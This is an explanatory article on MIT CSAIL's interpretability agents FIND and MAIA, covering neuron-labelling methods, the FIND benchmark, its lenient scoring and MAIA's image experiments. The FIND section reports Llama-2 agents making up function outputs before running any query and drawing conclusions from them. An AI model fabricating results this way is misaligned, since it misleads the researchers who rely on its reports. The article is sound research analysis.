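# MIT CSAIL's Automated Interpretability Agents: FIND and MAIA

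## What problem were these agents built to solve?

An automated interpretability agent (AIA) is a language model that runs experiments on another AI system to explain it. The agent chooses an input, reads the output, revises its hypothesis, and writes an explanation once it has enough evidence. This is a form of interpretability research, which tries to explain what a trained AI model computes and why it gives the outputs it does. A group at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) introduced the method in *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham et al., 2023), along with a collection of test functions whose true behaviour they knew in advance. The group then presented MAIA, an agent with image tools for studying vision models, in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024).

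The group wanted to save labour without giving up experiments. A researcher can work out what one small piece of a network responds to, but only very slowly. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report that after thousands of hours of studying such pieces, they had barely begun to understand a single vision model. Automatic methods were much faster, but they produced descriptions that nobody had tested.

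### Neurons, activations and exemplars

A neural network is made up of layers of small numerical components called neurons, or units. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number of its own, called its activation for that input. In an image classifier, a neuron's activation may be high for a photograph of a spaniel and near zero for one of a beach. In many vision models, a neuron has a separate activation for each region of the image, so researchers can also see where the activation was high.

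Training sets a neural network's weights, so no programmer decides what any neuron will respond to. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually run a large set of images through the network and keep those that activate the neuron most, called its exemplars. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, define the exemplar set as *E* = {*x* : *f*(*x*) > *η*}, where *f*(*x*) is the neuron's activation on input *x* and *η* is a threshold. In practice they kept the top 15 images for each neuron. If all 15 have dogs in the highlighted regions, the obvious description is "responds to dogs".

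A description like that lets people search a network by meaning. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures, half of which had the correct class name printed in the corner, then tested it on pictures with a random and usually wrong name. The printed name was a spurious feature, a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but not in general. The misleading names cut accuracy to 58.8%, from 69.9% on ordinary pictures. The researchers then did a keyword search of automatically written neuron descriptions for "text", "word" or "letter", found 300 matching neurons among the 1,024 they examined, and deleted 13 of them. Accuracy rose modestly, by 4.9 points, or by 3.1 when they chose the number of deletions without looking at the misleading pictures.

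The same work includes an example of a description that goes wrong. One neuron activates on both dog faces and cupcakes, which can look alike in photographs but are otherwise unrelated. The automatic description missed the cupcakes. Someone relying on it would not expect the neuron to activate on a picture of a bakery, or realize that deleting the neuron to change how the model handles dogs would also affect how it handles cakes.

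Olah and colleagues call a neuron of this kind polysemantic and consider such neurons a major obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a researcher has to untangle 25 possible connections from that single one. They think the cause is superposition, in which a network spreads each feature over many neurons, presumably to fit in more features than it has neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the same explanation.

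The survey also lists three conditions for showing that a neuron in a language model stands for "blue": its activation should be high whenever the word is "blue", it should be close to zero otherwise, and changing it by hand should push the model's output towards or away from blue things. Exemplars mainly test the first condition. They are chosen for their high activations, so 15 pictures of dogs don't rule out that the input with the next-highest activation is a picture of a cupcake.

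The cupcakes might also be missing from the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem for a neuron in BERT, a language model. The researchers left the network unchanged and gave it different sets of sentences. In one set, the top exemplars clearly suggested that the neuron responded to song titles. In 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top exemplars had nothing to do with song titles, and in a collection of books they suggested a third interpretation.

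People who study neurons by hand guard against this by making their own inputs. Olah and colleagues believed that certain neurons detected curves, so they drew curves with different orientations, bends and backgrounds, and checked that straight lines and sharp corners did not activate the neurons. They also rotated real photographs and watched one neuron's activation fade as its neighbour's rose. They still acknowledged that some rare, unrelated input might also activate the neurons.

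### From fixed labels to free text

Researchers automated the labelling of neurons before they automated the checking of those labels. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled a set of images in which people had marked objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they found the activation level that it exceeds only 0.5% of the time and marked the image regions where its activation was above that level. They scored each concept by dividing the area that these regions (*M*) shared with the concept's regions (*L*) by the total area the two covered, or |*M* ∩ *L*| / |*M* ∪ *L*|. The best-scoring concept became the neuron's label if its score passed 0.04.

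This gave researchers a number they could compare across networks, but the vocabulary was fixed, so a neuron that responded to something outside it could not get a correct label. The method also kept only the top concept, so a neuron that responded to both dog faces and cupcakes would have been labeled as only one of them. Bau and colleagues asked human raters to judge the labels for one scene classifier, restricting the comparison to neurons that people could interpret. Raters accepted 71% of the labels in the last of the layers tested and 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% of descriptions written by people.

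MILAN, which Hernandez and colleagues introduced in 2022, dropped the fixed list. They showed the exemplars of about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models to human annotators, three for each neuron, and trained a captioning model on the resulting 60,000 descriptions. For a new neuron with exemplars *E*, MILAN searches for the description *d* that maximises log *p*(*d* | *E*) − *λ* log *p*(*d*). The first term favours wording a person would probably use for these exemplars. The second, with *λ* set at 0.2, penalises wording that would fit almost any neuron. MILAN produced labels as specific as "splashes of water", but also some bad ones, such as "noodle dishes" for a neuron that responds to brass instruments and other things. Hernandez and colleagues warned that the descriptions were partial and possibly noisy because they are based on a fixed set of inputs.

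A year later, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to language models in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They gave GPT-4 passages of text together with a neuron's activation on each word or word fragment, and asked for a short explanation. A model then predicted the activations from the explanation alone, and the explanation's score measured how well the predictions matched the real values. OpenAI, where the team worked, released explanations for all 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2. A little over 1,000 of them, roughly one in 300, scored 0.8 or better, and the vast majority scored poorly.

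In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether a neuron activates on all the texts that fit its explanation and on no others. They found high error rates even for the highest-confidence explanations. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) re-examined a neuron that the OpenAI work had given a single meaning and found at least three: quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

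In each of these methods, someone chooses the inputs first and the description summarises them. The standard procedure doesn't then build new inputs that might prove the description wrong. Bills and colleagues came closest. Their score was a limited check, and in a further experiment they had GPT-4 suggest possible counterexamples, measured the neuron's activations on them and revised the explanation, which raised the scores. OpenAI said it hoped for models that would form, test and refine hypotheses as a human researcher does, and the MIT group based its whole method on that loop.

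### The group at MIT

Many of the same people worked on the labelling methods and the agents. Antonio Torralba, an MIT professor, co-wrote Network Dissection, MILAN, FIND and MAIA. David Bau, who led Network Dissection at CSAIL and later moved to Northeastern University, also worked on MILAN and FIND. Jacob Andreas of MIT co-wrote MILAN and both agent papers. Evan Hernandez, MILAN's first author, also worked on MAIA.

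Sarah Schwettmann and Tamar Rott Shaham share first authorship of FIND and MAIA. In *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, Gordon (2024) reported for CSAIL that the two and their colleagues presented FIND in December 2023 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Rott Shaham and colleagues presented MAIA at ICML, another main machine-learning conference, on 24 July 2024.

Schwettmann has since co-founded Transluce, a non-profit research lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems. MATS, a research training programme, lists her as Transluce's chief scientist and Neil Chowdhury, a co-author of FIND, as a member of its founding team. Rott Shaham joined Torralba's lab as a postdoctoral fellow in September 2022. The Weizmann Institute in Israel announced in *New Scientists 2025 2026* that it had recruited her to its computer science and applied mathematics department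 and that she would arrive in the fall of 2026.

### The agent's loop

The agent treats the system under study as a black box, so it can only supply inputs and read outputs. A general-purpose model, called the backbone, does the reasoning. FIND's strongest agent used GPT-4, and MAIA used GPT-4V, a version that also accepts images. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts MAIA's interface for an agent that can run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

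A run starts with a prompt that explains the task and how to query the system. The agent tries some inputs, looks for a pattern in the outputs and forms a hypothesis. It then picks new inputs for which that hypothesis and its rivals predict different outputs, and it keeps, narrows or drops the hypothesis based on the results. It repeats this process until it judges the evidence sufficient, then writes a final description.

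Schwettmann and colleagues print a complete run in which an agent, running on GPT-4, had to find the one concept that they had built a synthetic neuron to respond to. The neuron takes a word and returns a number between 0 and 1, which is higher when the word is more closely related to the concept.

| Round | Working hypothesis | Words chosen and values returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | car 0.98; cat, dog, fish, tree and house all below 0.002 |
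| 2 | None yet | bicycle 0.41; airplane 0.001; love, hate, happiness and sadness all below 0.001 |
| 3 | Something to do with transport | bus 0.98; train 0.13; boat below 0.001; walking, running, swimming, lion and television all below 0.002 |
| 4 | Ground transport, vehicles in particular | motorcycle 0.95; scooter 0.54; helicopter and submarine 0.001 |

The agent concluded that the neuron was selective for ground transportation vehicles. A one-pass labeller given only the six words from the first round would have had to choose between "cars", "machines", "things with wheels" and "transport", which all fitted. The agent could go on to test "boat" and "helicopter". A list drawn up beforehand may well omit those words, because they are worth trying only once somebody suspects transport.

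The agent also needs no specialised training. Schwettmann told Gordon that earlier methods for labelling neurons in vision models needed a model trained on human data for that one task, whereas an agent built from a language model could serve as a general interface for explaining other systems. More recent work by other researchers supports the case for revising a description after seeing new evidence. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits a language-model neuron's activations into separate meanings and refines each explanation against the neuron's actual activations. The resulting explanations track those activations significantly better than explanations written in a single pass.

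The loop still covers only part of the survey's test for "blue". Choosing inputs can establish what does and does not activate a neuron far better than exemplars can, but it does not establish how that activation affects the rest of the model. That requires changing the activation itself and observing the output, which an agent that only supplies inputs cannot do. OpenAI listed the same gap among the limits of its own explanations, since a neuron that activates on full stops might signal that a capital letter should come next, or it might count sentences.

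An agent that runs experiments may still not make full use of the results. Trains are ground transport, yet "train" scored only 0.13 in the third round, and the agent's final description doesn't account for this. The researchers had built the neuron around the concept of road transport. They could spot the discrepancy because they had chosen the concept themselves, whereas neurons in real networks have no known answer to check a description against.

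## How does FIND test an interpretability agent, and what did it show?

The road-transport neuron is one of 2,275 functions in FIND (Function Interpretation and Description). Each function is a Python script that the agent can run but not read. For functions on numbers and text, the agent writes both a description and code that should reproduce the function's behaviour. Schwettmann and colleagues score each explanation against the known correct answer.

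### The functions

FIND has 1,000 functions on numbers, 1,000 on strings of text and 275 "synthetic neural modules", which take words as input and imitate parts of a language model. The simplest numeric functions include |*x*|, straight lines and sine waves. The researchers then added complications like those they expected an agent to meet in real networks.

Composition combines two functions. With numbers, this means adding or multiplying them, as in (*ax* + *b*) + |*x*|. With strings, it means applying one after the other. For example, moving the last letter of "apple" one step along the alphabet and then reversing the result gives "flppa". Noise adds a random amount to each output, so *ax* + *b* becomes *ax* + *b* + *ε*, and the same input can give different outputs on different runs. A corrupted region is a set of inputs on which the function stops following its rule. One script returns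 |*x*| between two bounds and random values everywhere else. For approximation, the researchers trained a small neural network on 10,000 points from a function such as |*x*| and used the network in place of the formula, so the outputs are close but not exact. Each of these complications affects about 15% of the numeric functions, while 70% of the string functions are compositions.

A single language model, Vicuna-13B, produces the outputs of all 275 synthetic modules, 200 of which are synthetic neurons that detect concepts. The researchers instructed Vicuna to answer 1 if a word is related to the neuron's concept and 0 if it isn't. The neuron's output is *s* = *p*₁ / (*p*₀ + *p*₁), where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna assigns to 1 and 0. Of the 200 neurons, 140 detect a single concept and 60 detect either of two concepts, such as "time and duration" or "winter sports", to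 imitate real neurons that respond to several concepts.

The other 75 modules apply 25 factual relations, such as country to capital or gemstone to colour. Each relation has one intact version and two corrupted ones. A corrupted version of country to capital returns "undefined" for every country in South America.

The ground truth for these modules is the instruction the researchers gave Vicuna, which it didn't always follow. It applied the factual relations correctly 91.2% of the time. For the single-concept neurons, the output averaged 0.85 on words that people had linked to the concept and 0.08 on words linked to other concepts. A few neurons were much worse. The hiking neuron averaged only 0.38 on hiking words, and the neuron for "the relationship of an element to its class" averaged 0.71 on unrelated words. An agent could lose points for correctly describing what either neuron does,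 because its description wouldn't match the instruction.

### How FIND scores an explanation

For a numeric function *f*, FIND runs the agent's code *g* on inputs from −128 to 128 and computes a normalised mean squared error, E[(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))²] / E[*f*(*x*)²], where E is the average over the inputs. Dividing by E[*f*(*x*)²] scales the error to the size of the function's outputs. The code passes if the result is below 0.1. For string functions, FIND uses a stricter test, checking whether the code's output exactly matches the true output on ten test strings.

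Descriptions written in words need a judge to score them. The researchers tried asking GPT-4 whether a description agreed with the true one, but it treated "related to transportation" and "related to road transportation" as the same function, so they chose a multiple-choice format that they call a unit test. The judge sees the agent's description and three input-output pairs, one from the function itself and two from other functions of the same type. If the description is "maps a country to its capital", the judge should choose Germany → Berlin over Germany → Europe and ruby → red. For synthetic neurons the options are single words, so a description of the Greek mythology neuron should lead the judge to "Athena" rather than "skiing" or "GPU". Each description gets ten of these questions, and a judge that guessed at random would score 0.33.

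The judge is a second version of Vicuna-13B, which the researchers fine-tuned on 30,000 such questions. Given the correct descriptions, it chose the right option at least 95% of the time in every category. This slightly overstates its accuracy, because its training questions came from the same functions. A comparison with human raters is better evidence. They answered the same questions about GPT-4's descriptions, for samples of 25 functions, and their scores ranked the functions in largely the same order as Vicuna's. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.90 for concepts and 0.89 for relations. The researchers did not run this check on string functions, which they thought might require more expertise.

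### A wrong explanation that passes

Schwettmann and colleagues show a full run on the function *f*(*x*) = −4.5 tanh((2π/5.9)(*x* − 5.7)) + 5.2. Tanh (the hyperbolic tangent) is a smooth S-shaped curve, so this function stays near 9.7 for low inputs, drops steeply around *x* = 5.7, and then stays near 0.7.

GPT-4 found the two levels with a few widely spaced inputs. It then tested every whole number from −50 to 50 to locate the drop, which was a sensible experiment. The results included *f*(5) = 8.05, *f*(6) = 3.81 and *f*(7) = 1.23, so the answer was in front of it. GPT-4 nevertheless concluded that the function falls between −6 and 0, with "some noise", though this function has none. Its code amounts to:

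- *g*(*x*) = 9.7 when *x* ≤ −6
- *g*(*x*) = 9.7 − 9((*x* + 6)/6)² when −6 < *x* ≤ 0
- *g*(*x*) = 0.7 when *x* > 0

At *x* = 5, this code returns 0.7, although the agent had just measured 8.05.

It still passes, according to a calculation from the printed function and code rather than a published score. Between −128 and 128, the squared error adds up to about 521, with about 97 from inputs between −6 and 0 and about 424 from inputs above 0. The integral of *f*² over the same range is about 12,602, so the ratio is 0.041, less than half the permitted error.

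The code gets both levels right and is badly wrong on only about a dozen of the 256 units, so the mistake has little effect on the average. By the same calculation, code with a sudden drop anywhere between about −10 and 21 would pass. The choice of denominator also matters, because *f*² is large wherever the function is at 9.7. If FIND divided by the variance of *f* instead, the score would be 0.101 and the code would narrowly fail.

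### What the agents scored

The table gives the success rates of agents that started with no examples and had to find everything out by experiment.

| Backbone model | Numbers (code) | Strings (code) | Strings (description) | Concepts (description) | Relations (description) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
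| Llama-2 13B | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

GPT-4 was the best backbone in every column, but even with a lenient error limit, it produced acceptable code for only a third of the numeric functions. The two string columns cover the same functions, and the gap between 0.82 and 0.23 comes at least partly from how they are scored. A vague description is often enough to pick the right example out of three, whereas code has to get every letter right.

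The description scores also overstate accuracy, because a worthless description still scores about 0.33 by chance. If every description were either perfect or worthless, GPT-4's 0.56 on concepts would mean it described about a third of the neurons correctly.

Both Llama-2 models scored at chance on strings and concepts, and they often ran no experiments. In one printed example, where the hidden concept was journalism, Llama-2 made up values for "dog", "tree", "car" and "house" before the function had returned anything, then concluded from those values that the neuron responded to physical objects. On average, the Llama-2 agents exchanged 1.4 messages with a function, compared with 4.1 for GPT-4.

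The main result was that the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Schwettmann and colleagues don't show how they calculated this figure, and it doesn't follow in any obvious way from their table. Weighting GPT-4's scores by the number of functions in each category gives a failure rate of 42% if the string functions are scored by description, and 68% if they are scored by code. "About half" is a reasonable summary, but the exact figure depends heavily on how strict the scoring is.

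### Did experiments beat exemplars?

In the paper's introduction, the researchers state that the agents outperformed non-interactive methods, and Gordon repeated this in MIT's announcement. The scores only partly support this claim. The researchers also ran the same language models in two further settings. In the first, labeled MILAN after the earlier captioning method, the model saw the function's outputs on ten fixed inputs and had to describe the function from those alone. In the second, it saw the same ten examples and could then run its own experiments.

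| What the model had to work with | GPT-4, concepts | GPT-4, relations | GPT-3.5, concepts | GPT-3.5, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own experiments | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Exemplars | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Exemplars, then its own experiments | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.68 |

The GPT-4 agent without exemplars did far worse on concepts than GPT-4 given ten exemplars and no experiments, but slightly better on relations. The GPT-3.5 agent did worse on both than GPT-3.5 with exemplars alone. Only the combination of exemplars and experiments matched or beat exemplars alone for both models on both concepts and relations.

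The unaided agents were at a disadvantage, though. The exemplars came from lists of related words that people had drawn up for each function, and two of the ten were always relevant. An unaided agent had to find a relevant word itself. The models tended to begin with simple words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a neuron for arachnids or *The New York Times*, because an agent has no pattern to refine if every output is near zero. Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that the breadth of the search limited the agents, and Rott Shaham told Gordon that starting them from relevant inputs significantly improved their accuracy.

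So the first two rows compare starting information as much as method. The bottom two rows are a fairer test of what experiments add, because the model has the same exemplars in both. For GPT-4, experiments added nothing on concepts but 0.18 on relations, a large gain. For GPT-3.5, they added 0.07 on concepts and 0.04 on relations. There was no exemplar-only comparison for the 2,000 numeric and string functions.

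Later work on other black boxes gives stronger support for letting a model choose its own inputs. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to work out hidden programs, formal languages and equations. The model's accuracy stopped improving after about ten examples when it only received random ones, but it kept improving on all three kinds of problem when it could make its own queries after receiving ten examples.

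Geng and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the queries and answers from an earlier run. It did worse than when it had made the queries itself, so the gain didn't come only from having better data. But these records left out the analysis the model had written between queries, which may account for some of the difference.

### The corruptions that agents missed

The corrupted relations were meant to test whether an agent notices that a rule has exceptions. The agents almost never did, even though the prompt warned that the usual rule might not hold for some inputs and asked them to describe any exceptions. For example, an agent would describe the corrupted country-to-capital function in nearly the same words as the intact one, without mentioning that it returned "undefined" for South American countries.

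Yet the corrupted relations scored slightly higher than the intact ones. Only two of the ten test questions came from the corrupted region, so a judge using a description that omitted the corruption could still get the other eight right. The judge could also get those two right, since one working from "maps countries to capitals" might well choose Peru → undefined over ruby → red simply because Peru is a country. Schwettmann and colleagues attribute the result to the leniency of the unit test and suggest adding more questions from the corrupted region.

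This is a serious weakness in a test of interpretability tools. The researchers included corruptions because a real model may behave differently on some of its inputs, for example due to bias in its training data. Someone auditing a model would want to know about such exceptions, but FIND's main score hardly penalises an agent for missing them. The tanh example has the same problem, since the score depends much more on the long flat stretches than on the drop.

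### The limits of the benchmark

Schwettmann and colleagues describe FIND as a test of "necessary, but not sufficient" abilities. An agent that can't work out a simple function with a known answer is unlikely to explain a real neuron, but success on FIND doesn't show that it can. The benchmark doesn't measure whether an explanation leads to a useful discovery about a real model. Its problems are all black boxes, while most interpretability researchers can look inside the network they study. The group hoped to add problems in which an agent could examine the separate steps of a composed function.

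The scores are also from 2023, so they don't show what current models can do. There appear to be no published FIND results for any model released in 2025 or 2026. *MIB* (2025), a later interpretability benchmark, cites FIND but doesn't use it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) also cites FIND, but tests GPT-5.4 and other recent models on its own problems instead.

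Other researchers have also tested agents on hidden functions, but with stricter grading. In *CodeARC* (2025), an agent queries a hidden function and writes code to match it, then a checking tool searches for inputs on which the two differ. This check targets the kind of local error that FIND's averages can hide. Choosing good inputs remains a weak point in the agents' design. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) points out that CodeARC's standard agent has no explicit criterion for choosing its next query.

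The hardest of these tests now involve much more than reversing a word. *ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked six models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to rebuild simulated computer chips after experimenting only on their input and output pins. The agents passed every hidden test in 12.0% of attempts without a description of what the chip was for, and in 14.8% with a description of the chip and its pins. Sixteen submitted designs scored above 99% but still failed at least one test. A rule like FIND's, which tolerates a small average error, would probably have passed them.

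## How does MAIA experiment on vision models, and how good are its explanations?

MAIA experiments on neurons in real vision models, using the same loop that FIND's agents applied to numbers and text. Its backbone, GPT-4V, writes short Python programs that make pictures, run them through the model and record the neuron's activations. Rott Shaham and colleagues revised their paper in February 2025, adding a comparison with a second rival labelling method and a study with human readers. Both make MAIA's results look less impressive than they did in the first version.

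### How the agent runs an experiment

The agent's prompt includes a manual for two Python classes (collections of functions), System and Tools. To access a neuron through System, the agent specifies a model, a layer and a neuron number, then supplies a list of images. For each image, System returns the neuron's highest activation and a copy of the image with the most active region highlighted.

Tools contains the functions the agent uses to run experiments. One returns the neuron's top 15 exemplars from the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Another makes new images from written prompts, using the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5. A third makes an image and then uses the editing model InstructPix2Pix to alter it according to an instruction. The agent can also ask a fresh instance of GPT-4V to describe the highlighted regions or to say what several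 images have in common. That instance isn't given the agent's hypotheses, so they can't bias its answers. Finally, the agent chooses which results to save in a log, and it can't use unsaved results in later experiments.

One of the sample programs in the manual generates a picture of a dog standing on grass, replaces the dog with a lion and measures the neuron's activation on both pictures. If only the animal has changed, a large drop in activation suggests the neuron was responding to the dog and not to the grass. Exemplars can't show which of the two the neuron responds to if every dog in them is on grass.

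A second part of the prompt sets the task. To describe a neuron, the agent has to list several hypotheses, some general and some specific, and keep experimenting until it has proved or disproved all of them. It then writes a description and a short label, joining unrelated concepts with "OR". Researchers can give MAIA a different task by rewriting this part of the prompt.

### One neuron's investigation

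MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes how MAIA investigated one neuron. MAIA began with the neuron's exemplars, which showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of chins and necks. It proposed that the neuron might respond to facial expressions, chins or neckties. All three explanations fitted the photographs, since pictures of people in ties usually show their chins and faces too.

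The agent then generated and edited images to test each explanation separately. In one experiment, it added a bow tie to a picture of a human face, and the neuron's activation rose. Both pictures contained the face, so a face or chin alone couldn't account for the increase. Rott Shaham and colleagues also show the agent comparing a bow tie on a pet with one on a child, which tests whether the neuron responds to bow ties in different settings.

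This is much better evidence than a caption for 15 photographs, but it depends on the edit working. InstructPix2Pix sometimes fails to make unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase, and Stable Diffusion sometimes gives an attribute to the wrong object. If the editor had failed to draw the bow tie, the activation would probably have stayed about the same, and an agent that didn't check the picture could have ruled out the right answer. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that such errors sometimes lead MAIA to a wrong conclusion. They tell MAIA to ask for replacements rather than removals, which prevents some of these failures.

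The agent also makes mistakes of its own. In one example, it generated an underwater scene that activated a neuron more strongly than any exemplar had. It stopped there and wrote a description far too specific to that picture. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

The prompt may be part of the cause. It tells the agent to update its hypotheses only if new images produce higher activations than earlier ones. But a low activation can be just as informative. If the agent expects a neuron to respond to ties and a picture of a tie doesn't activate it, the hypothesis needs to change. An agent that followed the instruction literally would ignore that kind of evidence and look only for images that produce higher activations.

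### Can the descriptions predict activations?

Because the correct description of a neuron wasn't known, the researchers tested whether each description predicted how the neuron would respond to new images. For each description, GPT-4 wrote seven image prompts that should activate the neuron strongly and seven unrelated ones. With descriptions from MAIA, MILAN and a human expert, this made 42 prompts per neuron. For each description, a separate instance of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it worst. The image generator DALL-E 3 made images from the prompts, and the researchers measured the neuron's activation on them.

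Pooling the prompts helps expose incomplete descriptions. Suppose a neuron responds to trains and dogs, but one method has noticed only the trains. GPT-4 may then pick another method's dog prompt as unrelated to that description, and the dog picture will activate the neuron even though the description implies it shouldn't. If every method misses the dogs, probably none of the 42 pictures will test for them.

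The researchers sampled 100 neurons from each of three models: ResNet-152, an image classifier; DINO, which learned from images without labels; and CLIP, which learned to match images with text. Eight interpretability researchers described a quarter of the neurons, using the same tools and instructions as MAIA. They typically ran seven rounds of experiments per neuron, and up to 39 for the hard ones.

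The revised paper also includes CLIP-Dissect, a method that uses CLIP to match a neuron to a concept in a single pass. The table gives the average activation on the pictures that should have activated the neuron, so higher values are better within each column.

| Source of the description | ResNet-152 | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 2.99 | 1.03 | 2.79 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.37 | 0.44 | 3.36 |
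| MAIA | 3.50 | 1.93 | 3.41 |
| Human experts | 4.15 | 1.97 | 3.29 |

MAIA beat MILAN on all three models. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect was large on DINO but only 0.13 on ResNet-152 and 0.05 on CLIP. On those two models, the descriptions MAIA produced through a series of experiments were, on average, barely more predictive than the ones CLIP-Dissect produced in a single pass.

The scores also differ widely between layers, which the averages don't show. On ResNet-152, nearly all of MAIA's advantage over MILAN comes from the last of the five layers tested, where MAIA scored 7.10 and MILAN 5.41. In the other four, the two methods were within 0.05 of each other. Neurons in early layers often respond to simple patterns such as edges, which are hard to put into words, and none of the descriptions worked well for some of these neurons. In ResNet-152's second tested layer, MAIA's pictures meant to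 activate the neurons averaged 0.78, and its unrelated ones averaged 0.69. The experts did worse, with 0.46 and 0.64.

A few neurons with large activations can dominate a raw average. To check whether this affected the result, Rott Shaham and colleagues converted the activations to percentiles, and MAIA still scored higher than MILAN.

The comparison with experts is less certain, because the expert averages cover only about 25 neurons per model while MAIA's cover 100. The averages suggest a tie on DINO and CLIP and an expert lead on ResNet-152. In DINO's last tested layer, however, the gap between activating and unrelated pictures was 1.88 for the experts, 0.43 for MAIA and 0.38 for MILAN. The expert figure is only suggestive, because it is based on about six descriptions.

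### Are the descriptions as good as an expert's?

The researchers also followed FIND in building test cases with known answers. They made 85 synthetic vision neurons from two existing models, Grounding DINO and SAM. Grounding DINO finds objects that match a written phrase, and SAM traces their outlines. A synthetic neuron for "stripes" returns the striped part of a picture and a score for how well it matches the word.

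Some of these neurons respond to a single concept and others to either of two, such as trains or instruments. A third kind responds to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. This kind is a good test for an agent that can edit images, because the agent can start with an image of a dog on a leash and change only the leash. All 85 are simpler than many real neurons. The method can't imitate an edge detector, for example, or a neuron that responds to the spoke-like pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle wheels.

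Human judges saw the correct answer beside two descriptions and chose the better match. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the expert's 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Experts had described about 21 of these neurons and ten judges made each comparison, so the usual formula gives a margin of error of at least seven percentage points. The paper reports a margin of 0.1 points, which is far too small for so few judgements. The judges preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's 83% of the time, ten points higher than MAIA's rate against MILAN, though on a smaller set of neurons.

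Results like these are the basis for the claim that MAIA's descriptions are often "on par" with those of experts, but the results of the revised paper's user study were less favorable to MAIA. Participants used a description to predict a real neuron's activations, and would have been right 25% of the time by guessing. On ResNet-152, they were right 66.0% of the time with MILAN's descriptions, 78.5% with MAIA's and 85.5% with the experts'. The experts' descriptions also came first on DINO and CLIP.

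On ResNet-152, MAIA closed about two-thirds of the gap between MILAN and the experts, but readers still made about one and a half times as many mistakes with its descriptions as with the experts'. The user study deserves more weight than the tests on synthetic neurons because it used real neurons and measured whether a description helped people predict what a neuron would do, which is the purpose of a description. It is fairer to call MAIA's descriptions close to the experts' and clearly better than MILAN's than to call them "on par" with the experts'.

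The experts used the same flawed image tools as MAIA, and only one expert described each neuron. The study therefore doesn't compare MAIA with slower work, such as Olah and colleagues drawing their own curves to test curve detectors.

### Removing background cues from a dog classifier

A description can be slightly wrong and still be useful, so the researchers also tested MAIA on a practical task. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller image classifier, on Spawrious, a set of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds. In the training pictures, each breed tends to appear against a particular background, such as snow or jungle. The pairings change in the test pictures, so a classifier that has learned to identify breeds by their backgrounds will make mistakes.

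The classifier's last layer has 512 neurons. The researchers first picked the 50 most informative using ℓ1 regularisation, which pushes the weights of less useful neurons to zero. MAIA then studied each of the 50 separately. It often generated images of all four breeds in different surroundings, and it labelled a neuron "selective" only if the neuron responded to one breed regardless of the background. The researchers prompted it to reject a neuron when in doubt.

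MAIA kept 22 of the 50 neurons. The researchers trained a simple classifier on only those 22, still using the data with the misleading backgrounds. The balanced data in the table are sets of 320 pictures in which breed and background are not linked.

| How the neurons were chosen | Neurons | Balanced data? | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 512 | No | 0.731 |
| Statistical selection | 50 | No | 0.779 |
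| Random choice from those 50 | 22 | No | 0.705 |
| Statistical selection | 22 | No | 0.757 |
| MAIA | 22 | No | 0.837 |
| Statistical selection | 147 | Yes | 0.830 |
| Statistical selection | 22 | Yes | 0.865 |

A selection based on MILAN reached 0.786. MAIA did clearly better, closing about four-fifths of the gap between the original model and the best result with balanced data. This is the strongest evidence that MAIA's experiments are useful, because the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a description.

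The comparison between MAIA's 22 neurons and the 22 statistically selected ones isn't quite equal, because the researchers fitted a new classifier without regularisation to MAIA's neurons but tested the others with the regularised weights. This could explain some of the gap between 0.757 and 0.837. It can't explain the whole improvement, because the random selections also got a new unregularised classifier and still scored below the original model.

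MAIA also had help that the statistical method didn't. Its prompt listed the breeds and the five environments in the data, and defined any dependence on something other than the dog as spurious. The prompt left out which breed went with which background, but a person had already worked out what kind of cue to distrust. That might be the hardest part with a medical classifier, for example. The images also suited MAIA, because Spawrious was made with Stable Diffusion v1.4 and MAIA generates its test images with v1.5. The test images therefore probably looked more like the training data than they would for a classifier trained on photographs.

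### Looking for biases in ResNet-152

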